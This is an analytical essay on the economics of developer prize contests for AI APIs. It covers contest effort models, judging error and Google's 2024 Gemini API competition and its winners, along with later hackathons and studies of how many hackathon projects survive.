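
Each entrant adds effort until another dollar of it raises the expected winnings by only a dollar. For equally able entrants, Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, gives a result that simplifies to:

G = (n − 1)V ÷ n²

With a $1 million prize, two entrants would spend $250,000 each, ten would spend $90,000 each, and 3,000 would spend about $333 each. At $1 a minute, $333 pays for five and a half hours, enough to build a wrapper and film it. Together, the 3,000 entrants would spend almost $1 million, all of it on small apps.

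Dividing the contest into categories doesn't solve this problem. If the sponsor creates 30 categories, each with 100 entrants and a $33,333 prize, every entrant spends $330, because the prize money per entrant is the same as before. Cheaper programming does help, because Corchón's full formula divides effort by its unit cost. If a coding agent halves the cost of writing software, the same $333 buys twice as much software.

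People may spend more than the model predicts. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites reviews of laboratory experiments in which this happened often. Overconfidence may be one reason. In *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025), entrants overestimate the effect of their own effort by a factor λ, and more overconfidence lowers effort only when λ is larger than the number of other entrants. With 3,000 entrants, any realistic overconfidence should therefore raise effort. If all of them believed their effort counted double, each would spend about $666, which is still only 11 hours of work.

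Some people won't enter at all. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models a contest in which each person chooses whether to search, and shows that inviting more people can lower the chance that anyone succeeds. If the prize is $50,000, and each participant has costs of at least $500 and a 2% chance of finding a marketable use, only about 80 people can expect to cover their costs, however many the sponsor invites. The chance that at least one of them finds a use is about 80%, and inviting a million more people wouldn't raise it. Doubling the prize would raise it to about 98%.

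This limit disappears if some people gain at least as much from taking part as they put into it. A sponsor therefore has good reason to care about what entrants want besides the prize.

### What draws entrants besides the prize

TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests, offered cash in only about a third of its regular algorithm contests. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) report in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* that its executives saw little difference in performance with or without cash. Competitors cared about their public ratings, partly because companies such as Google and Microsoft encouraged some job applicants to get a TopCoder rating. Many also liked competing, and the best took it personally when they didn't win.

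*Cash or Non-Cash?* (Riedl, Füller and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with more than 1,000 participants in which people in a nonprofit contest could choose their own reward. Cash was the most popular single option, at 28%, but 49% chose a non-cash reward and 23% made no choice. In a second experiment, people who could choose between cash and a donation produced better ideas than those who couldn't, but didn't work harder.

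In a third experiment, people put in less effort for a for-profit sponsor, and less still when the reward wasn't cash. In a fourth, gig workers showed no interest in non-cash rewards. A company that offers developers a badge or a blog mention may therefore get less work from them than a charity would, unless the recognition helps their careers.

### When a larger field gives a better winner

Economists had often recommended small contests, sometimes with only two entrants, to keep effort high. Terwiesch and Xu show that this advice can be wrong when the sponsor needs only one good result. Their "ideation projects" come closest to an app contest. The sponsor wants new ideas, and entrants can't be sure what it will like. Let θ measure how much extra effort improves an entry, and μ how widely entries vary in how well they suit the sponsor. In their model, the value of a large field grows roughly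 with:

(μ − θ) × ln n

A tenfold increase in entrants adds about 2.3μ through greater variety and subtracts about 2.3θ through lower effort. Entrants can cover their costs in a large contest only if μ is greater than θ, so whenever a large contest is workable, it is also best for a sponsor who cares only about the winner. But if the sponsor cares about the average entry, extra entrants only make the outcome worse, because they reduce effort and the sponsor doesn't benefit from one exceptional result.

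Entrants also put in less effort when they can't predict what the sponsor will like, because they have less to gain from improving their work. In the same model, doubling μ halves their effort.

Boudreau and colleagues tested the trade-off with TopCoder's records from 2001 to 2007. In each contest, the company divided competitors into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, who all had 75 minutes to solve the same three problems. Software scored the solutions. Almost all the rooms had 15 to 20 people, and the number varied partly because some people who signed up didn't appear. This let the researchers compare rooms of different sizes on the same problem, while adjusting for the competitors' skill. They had 9,661 room results on 645 problems.

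They treated a problem as uncertain if it combined several fields, such as geometry and graph theory, because no standard method would solve it. The table shows how each additional competitor changed the scores.

| Problems | Average score in the room | Top score in the room |
|---|---|---|
| All | −4.63 | −0.88 |
| One field | −8.07 | −5.46 |
| Several fields | −2.32 | +2.19 |

More rivals lowered the average score on both kinds of problem, as the Tullock model would predict. The effect on the top score, which averaged 314, depended on how uncertain the problem was. Going from 15 to 20 competitors lowered the top score by about 27 points on single-field problems and raised it by about 11 on the more uncertain ones. The 11-point estimate is imprecise, so the safer conclusion is that extra rivals did not lower the top score on uncertain problems.

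Finding a use for a language model is far more uncertain than solving any problem that comes with a set of tests, and that uncertainty favours open entry. But the study only covers adding a few people to a room, and the same pattern may not hold between 1,000 and 3,000 entrants. TopCoder could also identify its best solution almost without error because software checked every one against hundreds of cases, while app contests usually depend on people's opinions.

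### What happens when judges make mistakes

The judges choose the entry that seems best to them, which may not be the one that would do best with users. Let r be the correlation between judged and true quality, where 1 means that judges rank entries perfectly and 0 that their scores are unrelated to quality. If both follow a normal distribution, the winner's expected true quality is:

r × expected best of n

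| | 10 entries | 100 entries | 1,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| r = 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.51 | 1.94 |
| r = 0.9 | 1.39 | 2.26 | 2.92 |

A sponsor that watches a three-minute video of each of 1,000 entries spends 50 hours judging. In the same time, it could test ten entries for five hours each. If r is 0.3 for the videos and 0.9 for the tests, the smaller contest has the better winner, at 1.39 standard deviations above average compared with 0.97 for the larger one. To match that by watching videos, the sponsor would need almost 300,000 entries.

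The values of r here are only illustrations. To measure r properly, a sponsor would have to track both the losing and winning apps to find out which ones people kept using. A contest with an objective target avoids most of this problem. The Netflix Prize, for example, offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in the company's film recommendations, and software could measure how well each entry met that target. There is no similar test of whether people will still want an app next year.

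Judging error doesn't affect all apps equally. A video shows a polished screen and a quick answer but hides the work of checking that answer. Suppose a judge's score combines an app's usefulness with its showiness, and the two are unrelated. If the correlation between usefulness and score is r = 0.3, usefulness explains only 9% of the variation in scores. The winner of a 1,000-entry contest would then be 0.97 standard deviations above average in usefulness and 3.09 in showiness.

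For example, a trip planner can fill the screen with a complete itinerary within 30 seconds. A tool that extracts figures from invoices and puts the source beside each one is dull to watch, and a three-minute demo can't show its main benefit, which is that an accountant finishes checking an hour earlier. The invoice tool may lose even if every judge is honest and competent.

Entrants also respond to the way they are judged. An entrant with $333 who expects the judges to watch only a video will spend more on the video and less on error handling, which the judges won't see. The correlation between judged and true quality may therefore weaken as entrants learn what wins. Asking for a working app helps only if the judges use it, preferably with their own inputs.

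### What the sponsor and the entrants get

A contest with a $1 million prize, $200,000 in running costs and 3,000 entrants costs its sponsor $400 per entrant. If one entrant in 20 becomes a regular API customer, those 150 customers have to bring in an average of $8,000 each in gross profit for API sales to cover the contest's cost. A single successful startup could bring in the full $1.2 million, but most small apps would use far too few tokens to bring in $8,000.

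The contest also tests the sponsor's new API, because thousands of developers trying it in the same month will find bugs and confusing instructions. Their entries show what people think the technology is for, but also what is easy to build in a weekend. The sponsor can hire some of the best entrants, whose work it has already seen. News of the prize reaches people who would ignore an advertisement.

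These benefits grow at different rates as the number of entrants rises. Going from 1,000 to 3,000 entrants raises the expected quality of the best entry by only about 10%, but it could triple the number of new API users. A sponsor that mainly wants sign-ups should therefore prefer a very large contest, even if its judges can't examine the entries properly. A sponsor that wants publicity has a reason to choose a winner with a good story. So a contest can succeed for its sponsor without finding a marketable use.

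Some sponsors pay prizes partly in API credits, which can cost them much less than cash. If answering requests costs the sponsor 40 cents for each dollar it charges, $50,000 in credits costs it $20,000, or less if the winner doesn't use them all. But a developer who would otherwise have spent $5,000 on the API saves only that much, so the prize may motivate that developer about as much as $5,000 in cash. Credits are worth most to a winner who keeps developing the app, which helps the search for uses, and they give that winner a reason to stay with the sponsor's model.

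For a typical entrant, the cash alone rarely justifies much work. At $1 a minute, someone who spends 40 hours on an entry gives up $2,400 of time for an average of $333 in winnings. To break even, this person needs to be about seven times as likely to win as the average entrant, or to get about $2,070 worth of something else, such as a new skill, a project to show to employers, or an introduction to customers. Climate CoLab's winners, for instance, could present their ideas to people who might carry them out.

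A developer who already has a product can enter with much less work, perhaps only making a video and filling out a form. Such entries are also more likely to have real users. But a developer with a valuable idea may prefer to keep it out of a contest whose sponsor makes a general assistant, because the sponsor could add the same function to its own product.

### Other ways to pay for the search

A sponsor can make the reward depend on something harder to fake than a good demonstration.

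| Reward | What the developer is paid for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prize for a demonstration | A high score from the judges | Favours apps that look good for three minutes |
| Reward for usage | People who are still using the app after, say, 90 days | Favours developers who already have an audience, and invites fraud |
| Staged funding | Progress from one round to the next | Takes months, and each round needs careful judging |
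| Paid pilot | A trial on a customer's real work | Tests few ideas, mostly ones the customer already recognises |

Terwiesch and Xu examine a reward that rises with the winner's performance, such as the share of profits that the office supplies retailer Staples gave successful inventors. In contests for new ideas, this reward earns the sponsor more than a fixed prize, because extra effort raises both the chance of winning and the size of the reward. The advantage shrinks as the number of entrants grows, so the reward would add little effort in a contest with 3,000 entrants. But they assume that the sponsor recognises the best entry. When judges are unreliable, paying developers according to how much people use their apps has another benefit, because users decide which apps are best.

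Paying developers for usage can encourage cheating. If a sponsor pays $10 for every user who is still active after 90 days, a developer who can create a convincing fake user for $2 makes $8 on each. If the sponsor pays a bonus on sales instead, developers who buy their own app lose the store's 15% commission, so cheating is unprofitable if the bonus is less than 15 cents per dollar. Either scheme undervalues an app like Gaze Link, which helps people who can't speak or move, because it may have few users but be worth more to each of them than a popular game is to each player.

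Staged funding addresses both effort and judging. Terwiesch and Xu suggest a large first round that requires little work, then a small second round for the best entrants. Under the Tullock formula, ten finalists competing for $1 million would each spend $90,000, enough for months of development instead of an afternoon. In Climate CoLab's version, judges chose semi-finalists and advised them on improving their proposals before selecting the finalists.

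Judging in two rounds also improves the selection. Suppose the judges watch 1,000 videos at r = 0.3, keep the top ten, then test each of those for five hours at r = 0.9. This takes 100 hours, and the winner should be about 2.1 standard deviations above average, even before the finalists do any more work. Spending all 100 hours on careful tests of 20 random entries would give about 1.7. The calculation assumes that the judging errors in the two rounds are unrelated. If the same showy features impress both sets of judges, the gain will be smaller.

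A paid pilot is the most realistic test of a use. The customer tries the app on its own documents, and its staff spend time checking the output and can compare it with what their old method produced. A customer that pays part of the cost also has a reason to stop if the app doesn't help. But at $50,000 each, $1 million buys only 20 pilots, and an app that suits one company's habits may not suit another's.

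Pilots also depend on customers to suggest tasks, and Evans's divorce lawyer wouldn't think of most of them. A contest can supply ideas that no customer would request. A sponsor could therefore use a contest to choose ten apps, then spend half the prize money on three-month trials of them, each with a customer who has the problem the app is meant to solve.

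## What developer contests have produced

Google's 2024 Gemini API Developer Competition, in which Trippy and Gaze Link won prizes, is a good contest to follow from start to finish because Google published its scoring system and the entrants argued about the results at length on a public forum.

### The rules of Google's 2024 contest

The contest ran from May to August 2024. Under Google's *Rules and restrictions*, each entrant applied alone and submitted an app, its code, and a video of 30 seconds to three minutes. The app had to use a Gemini model. The prizes totaled $1.26 million. The grand prize was $60,000 in cash and a 1981 DeLorean, the car from the film *Back to the Future*, converted to run on electricity. Google valued the grand prize at $260,000, less than the $300,000 it offered for the most impactful app.

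The judges answered 13 questions about each entry, each worth up to five points.

| Category | Points | What the judges asked |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 15 | Can everyone use it easily? Could it help the environment? Could it improve people's lives? |
| Remarkability | 10 | Does it surprise people who know LLMs well? Does it surprise people who don't? |
| Creativity | 15 | Does it work differently from well-known apps? Does it feel different to use? Did the developer solve problems creatively? |
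| Usefulness | 15 | Does it have a clear target user? Does it address that user's needs? How well does it meet them? |
| Execution | 10 | Is the software well designed? Is the use of the model well designed? |

None of the judging questions covered whether anyone used the app, returned to it or paid for it. Surprise and creativity were worth 25 points, while how well the app met its users' needs was worth five. Google judged the grand prize only on impact, creativity and usefulness, not on the quality of the software. If two entries tied for another award, the judges compared the impact of their videos.

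Google received more than 3,000 entries, according to *Google*, a page by Hello Monday, the design agency that worked on the contest. Some entries were not serious attempts. One entrant's *List of possible disqualified projects based on the time duration* includes videos that lasted five to 13 seconds.

### The nine winning apps

Nine apps shared the 11 awards, which Google announced in November 2024. Flutter, ARCore and Firebase are Google tools that entrants could use.

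| App | Award | What it does | What people would do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayu | Best overall | Operates other programs by voice and gesture | Use a mouse and keyboard |
| Vite Vere | Most impactful, people's choice | Guides people with cognitive disabilities through everyday tasks | Ask a carer |
| Prospera | Most useful, best Flutter app | Coaches salespeople during a conversation | Ask a manager afterwards |
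| Outdraw AI | Most creative | Challenges players to draw things that people recognise and the AI doesn't | Play another party game |
| Gaze Link | Best Android app | Expands words chosen by eye into sentences | Spell out each sentence |
| ViddyScribe | Best web app | Adds spoken descriptions to videos for blind viewers | Pay a professional, or go without |
| Trippy | Best Firebase app | Plans trips | Use a general assistant and search sites |
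| Pen Apple | Best game | Works out what a playing card does from its name | Play another card game |
| Everies | Best ARCore app | Gives household objects a face and something to say | Nothing |

The three apps for people with disabilities face the weakest competition, because the alternatives are slow, expensive or don't exist. None of the nine apps writes code, although coding has become the strongest market for language models.

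### Did the judges open the apps?

In Lloyd H.'s forum thread *Gemini API Competition*, several entrants reported that nobody had tried their apps. One had given the judges login details that nobody used. Another had to cut most of an augmented reality app from the three-minute video, yet saw almost no outside visitors on the server. Some complained that their videos had only one or two views, but this is weaker evidence because the judges may have watched copies the entrants had uploaded to Google.

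In a second thread, Lloyd's *A note to all*, an entrant says the organisers reviewed more than 400 hours of video. At three minutes each, 3,000 videos last 150 hours, so the judges would have had time to watch each one more than twice. Trying every app for 15 minutes would have taken another 750 hours. Google may have tested only a shortlist to save time, which would be sensible, but it would then have chosen which apps to test based on their videos.

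Most of the people who complained had lost, and some of their objections to the winners were weak. One entrant in Hightower's *A note to all* called Vite Vere a straightforward wrapper because people could often get the same results from Gemini directly. But someone with a cognitive disability may not be able to write the right request, so the app's fixed instruction could be its most valuable part.

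Another critic pointed out that Jayu resembled Open Interface, an open-source program already public when the contest began. Jayu's developer replied that he hadn't known about similar projects and had written the whole app in two months. Elsewhere in the thread, the critic also argued that programs that control a computer by looking at its screen were useless.

The critic was wrong about that. In October 2024, a month before Google announced the winners, Anthropic had released a model that could operate a computer, and general assistants now do such work routinely. The judges had therefore picked a use with a market, but the model makers were about to enter that market themselves.

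### What became of the winners

ViddyScribe has the clearest record as a product. Patrick Burton, co-founder of Benvision, had struggled to add descriptions to videos by hand. Double Tap's *How ViddyScribe Is Bringing Real-Time Audio Description to YouTube* reports that ViddyScribe now offers subscriptions and can describe YouTube videos as they play. It also helps organisations meet accessibility standards in the US and the EU, so its paying customers may not be the ones listening to the descriptions.

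Suppose a professional charges $20 per minute of video to describe it, so a ten-minute video costs $200. If an app charges $10 and a sighted employee paid $1 a minute spends 20 minutes correcting the result, the organisation pays $30. Few of the other winners compete with such an expensive alternative.

ViddyScribe also has rivals. In August 2026, a developer named Martijn posted *New video audio description tool* (2026) on a forum for blind Apple users, inviting them to test his service. One tester preferred it to ViddyScribe, which he said often described scenes in the wrong order. Another ran a video of hummingbirds through Martijn's tool and a third product, and one described a flock while the other described two birds. A blind viewer has no direct way to tell which description is right. Martijn said the service cost too much to run to include in his existing app's subscription, and one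 customer threatened to cancel rather than pay twice.

These comments suggest that people were still using ViddyScribe almost two years after it won. They don't show how many customers it has or whether it makes a profit.

Work on Vite Vere also continued after the contest. In late 2025, an offline version won a prize in another Google contest, for apps built on the company's small open model Gemma 3n. The prize is not evidence that the app has sold.

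Jayu seems to have been more useful as education for its developer than as a product. Jonathan Ouyang was a student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Jayu was the first software project he completed from start to finish. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Science Student, Winner of Google AI Contest, Dreams Big* (2025) describes his robotics research and his plans for a PhD, but does not mention a release of Jayu or any customers.

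### Which uses later contests rewarded

Google has since run many more contests, most of them shorter. The Nano Banana hackathon of September 2025, named after an image model, gave entrants 48 hours. Neowin's *Google announces Nano Banana hackathon winners, awards $400,000 in prizes* reports that 50 of the 832 projects won. Each winner received $5,000 in Gemini credits and about $3,000 in credits from two other companies, but no cash. Innovation and "wow" factor made up 40% of the score. The winners included one app that turns location data into an illustrated diary and another that recreates famous paintings as real scenes.

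In December 2025, Google DeepMind gave entrants about a week to build something with Gemini 3 Pro. *Kaggle × Google DeepMind Gemini 3 Pro Hackathon*, an outside analysis, lists the 50 winners, who shared $500,000. Forty of them worked alone. The Gemini Live Agent Challenge, which ended in spring 2026, asked for agents that see, hear and speak. It drew 11,878 participants and 1,536 projects (Panigrahi, 2026, *Gemini Live Agent Challenge*).

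The table sorts the winners of three contests by type of use. Some apps could fit more than one row.

| Type of use | 2024 contest, 9 winners | Gemini 3 contest, 50 winners | Live Agent Challenge, 12 winners and honourable mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Education, coaching and memory | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Creative work, games and companionship | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Science | 0 | 7 | 0 |
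| Health and accessibility | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Business, finance and compliance | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Operating a computer or machine | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Other | 1 | 2 | 1 |

These numbers reflect the design of the contests more than demand. The Live Agent Challenge had a category for agents that navigate a screen, so it produced several. The analysis of the Gemini 3 contest covers only winners, which makes it weak evidence for its conclusion that apps for a narrow group, such as Lego collectors or migraine patients, beat general ones. The losing entries may have been just as narrow.

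The Live Agent Challenge also favoured an impressive idea over one that would be easier to sell. The grand prize went to ORION, a voice assistant for surgeons who operate with robots. A hospital would need strong evidence of safety before using it, since a wrong answer could injure a patient. Call My Parts, which phones suppliers to find used car parts and compares their prices, received only an honourable mention. If a mechanic would otherwise spend 40 minutes on those calls, the app saves about $40 each time. The mechanic can check the answer with one call to the cheapest supplier.

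Anthropic's Claude Code contest in February 2026 came closer to solving the problem of Evans's divorce lawyer, who doesn't think about software. Mike Brown, a lawyer, won first prize with an app that helps builders in California respond when officials send back a permit application. A cardiologist won third place with an app that helps patients understand a medical appointment afterwards. Both winners knew the work well and used a coding agent to build the software. This is a promising way to find uses for language models, though a prize doesn't show that builders or patients would keep using the apps.

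Some organisers now steer entrants towards certain problems or away from certain kinds of app. A five-month contest in India in 2025 drew more than 270,000 developers, and partners such as a cement company, a travel agency and a state government supplied the tasks, according to Outlook Business' *Google Cloud Gen AI Hackathon 2025*. Each task therefore had a possible customer. The organisers of a one-day hackathon just after Google's I/O conference in May 2026 planned to show entrants a slide of what not to build. According to the event's Meetup page, the list included basic retrieval apps (the kind that let users chat with a PDF) and medical or mental health bots.

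### A contest that required revenue

The 2026 Build with Gemini XPRIZE, run by the XPRIZE foundation and Google, directly tested whether entrants could find a market. They had from 19 May to 17 August to launch a business, find users and earn money, and XPRIZE warned them that projections alone wouldn't win. Business viability made up a third of the score. The rest depended on how far AI ran the business and how much good the business did in its category, such as education or services for small firms. A separate organisation checked the entries before judges chose five finalists.

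Google's AI hackathon offered $2 million in prizes, ranging from $500,000 for first place to 20 smaller prizes of $50,000 each (Kini AI, *Google's Biggest AI Hackathon Ever is Live*, 2026). In September, XPRIZE (2026) gave first place to Lucas Martinic's Polyfork.

These rules are much better than a score for surprise, but 90 days is too short to show retention. Someone who subscribes on day 30 can make at most three monthly payments before the contest ends. At the typical first renewal rate of 55%, an entrant who signed up 100 people in the final month would report 100 paying customers, then lose 45 of them after the deadline. A large prize also encourages entrants to lose money on early sales. They could sell a $50 service for $5, or spend $2,000 on advertising to get $500 of sales, because the loss is tiny compared with the $500,000 prize. A sponsor could reduce both problems by paying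 half the prize a year later, and only if the customers had stayed.

### How many hackathon projects continue

Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb (2020), in *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?*, followed 592 projects from 73 in-person hackathons in spring 2018, most of them at universities. They measured activity by commits, which are saved changes to a project's code. After the event, 35% of the projects had at least one commit. By the sixth day 17% were still active, and after five months 3.6% were, or about 21 projects. The paper's introduction gives the last figure as about 5%.

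Winning a prize made teams more likely to continue their projects at first, especially when prizes were rare. In the researchers' model, when two of 20 teams won prizes, a winner's odds of continuing through the first week were about five times a losing team's. When ten of 20 won, a winner's odds were about two and a half times as high. Winning had no clear effect after the first week. Even the early effect may not come from the prize, since a good project is more likely both to win and to seem worth continuing.

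Projects were more likely to survive long term if the team members had varied skills and already knew the technology they were using. Teams that planned to find more users, raise money or start a company were about 42% less likely to stop at any given point. Most teams instead planned to add features, which made no detectable difference. Teams that made very frequent changes in the first week were more likely to give up later, perhaps because they were polishing a demonstration.

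Lukas McIntosh and Caroline Hardin found a similar drop in a larger study of 11,889 projects from US student hackathons in 2018 and 2019 (described in Wilson, 2021, *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?*). About 77% of commits came in the first week, and only 7% of projects had any activity six months after the event. The average project had commits on just three days.

Parts of a project can survive after its team stops working on it. Mahmoud, Dey and colleagues (2022), in *One-off Events?*, traced the code from 22,183 hackathon projects and found that other projects had copied about a third of what teams wrote during the events. Most of the copying was in small projects, and the original programmers often didn't know about it. The study counted only exact copies of whole files, so it missed code that people had adapted and ideas they had rebuilt from scratch.

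Newer data could show whether language models have changed these rates. *HackRep* (Halmans, Paganini and colleagues, 2026) collects 100,356 hackathon projects from the previous five years on GitHub, a website where programmers store code. It covers projects that used the word "hackathon", excluding templates, simple websites and projects without a description or any commits. The typical event seems to have lasted about 36 hours, and the average team had three members. The paper suggests future research on whether projects continue after the event but doesn't give a survival rate. A rate calculated from this dataset may be too low, because a team that turns its project into a company may delete the word "hackathon" from the description, and the search would then miss it.

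All of these studies measure work on code, not sales. A finished app can earn money for months without a commit, and a programmer can update a hobby project every week that nobody else uses. A team may also move its code to a private repository when it starts a company, which makes the project look abandoned. The survival rates come from 2018 and 2019, before coding agents existed. An agent can now produce a month of commits in an afternoon, so commits are an even weaker sign that anyone cares about a project.

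### Products that began in contests

A platform contest can find an app that becomes a large business, as the Android Developer Challenge of 2008 did. Google held the contest before the first Android phone went on sale, and received 1,788 entries. It gave 50 finalists $25,000 each to improve their apps, then awarded $275,000 to each of the ten best and $100,000 to each of the next ten. One of the top ten was Life360, which lets family members see each other's locations. Life360 is now a public company and had revenue of $371 million in 2024.

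Another top-ten winner, cab4me, let people find and call a nearby taxi from a map on their phone. Uber started a year later. The judges had recognised one of the most valuable uses of a smartphone, but a different company built the business. Uber's success depended on recruiting drivers and taking payments, which an entrant couldn't show in a prototype. Similarly, Jayu's judges recognised a valuable use that other companies turned into a product.

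Smaller hackathons have also produced lasting companies. Two programmers built the group messaging app GroupMe at a TechCrunch hackathon in New York in May 2010, and Skype bought the company the following year. The founders of Zapier, which connects business applications, built their first version at a weekend startup event in Missouri in 2011. These examples don't show how often this happens, because people remember the successes and forget the thousands of other projects.

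If one entry in 2,000 becomes a major company, a contest with 3,000 entries has a 78% chance of containing at least one. The 2024 contest may therefore have received a valuable idea that the judges passed over. It may also have had worse odds than the 2008 Android contest, because its entrants had to compete with general assistants from the start, while Android had no established apps yet.

### Teaching and publicity

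Defenders of contests can reply that most projects were never meant to survive. *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (Pe-Than and Nolte, 2018) lists other aims of hackathons, including learning a skill, forming a community and having fun. Discussing the student projects, Wilson says that in his experience people go to hackathons to meet others and to learn how programmers combine and review their work, which a count of commits does not measure.

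Some entrants in the 2024 contest benefited without winning. One wrote that the contest had made him finish an idea that might otherwise have stayed in his notebook. Another built CassavaPulse, an app for cassava, which feeds people across Africa, Asia and Latin America. After Google published the entries, a company in Singapore saw the app's video and proposed working with the developer. The publicity may have been worth more to that developer than a small prize.

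The evidence that contests teach developers is still mostly anecdotal. To measure how much entrants learn, researchers would have to compare them with similar developers who spent the same hours on a course or on their own projects. Many people who sign up never finish anything. According to *AI Genesis*, 602 teams formed for the November 2025 contest of that name on the site lablab.ai, but they submitted only 259 projects. The people who dropped out may have learned something, but they didn't get the experience of completing a whole program, which Ouyang valued.

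The case for contests as publicity is stronger. Hello Monday, an agency paid to help run the 2024 contest, says it was designed to promote the Gemini API and calls it a resounding success, with more than 350,000 votes for the people's choice award. Praise from a paid agency means little, but the votes show that the contest reached far more people than the 3,000 who entered. The prizes cost Google $1.26 million, or about $3.60 per vote. Whether that was a good price depends on how many of those people went on to use Gemini, which the vote count doesn't measure.

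Publicity can also conflict with the search for uses, because a sponsor that mainly wants attention has little reason to check on the winners a year later. One entrant complained in *A note to all* that nobody should sacrifice developers' efforts "for the sake of a marketing strategy". Google could have answered part of that complaint with little effort by asking each winner, a year after the contest, how many people still used the app and how many paid, and publishing the answers.
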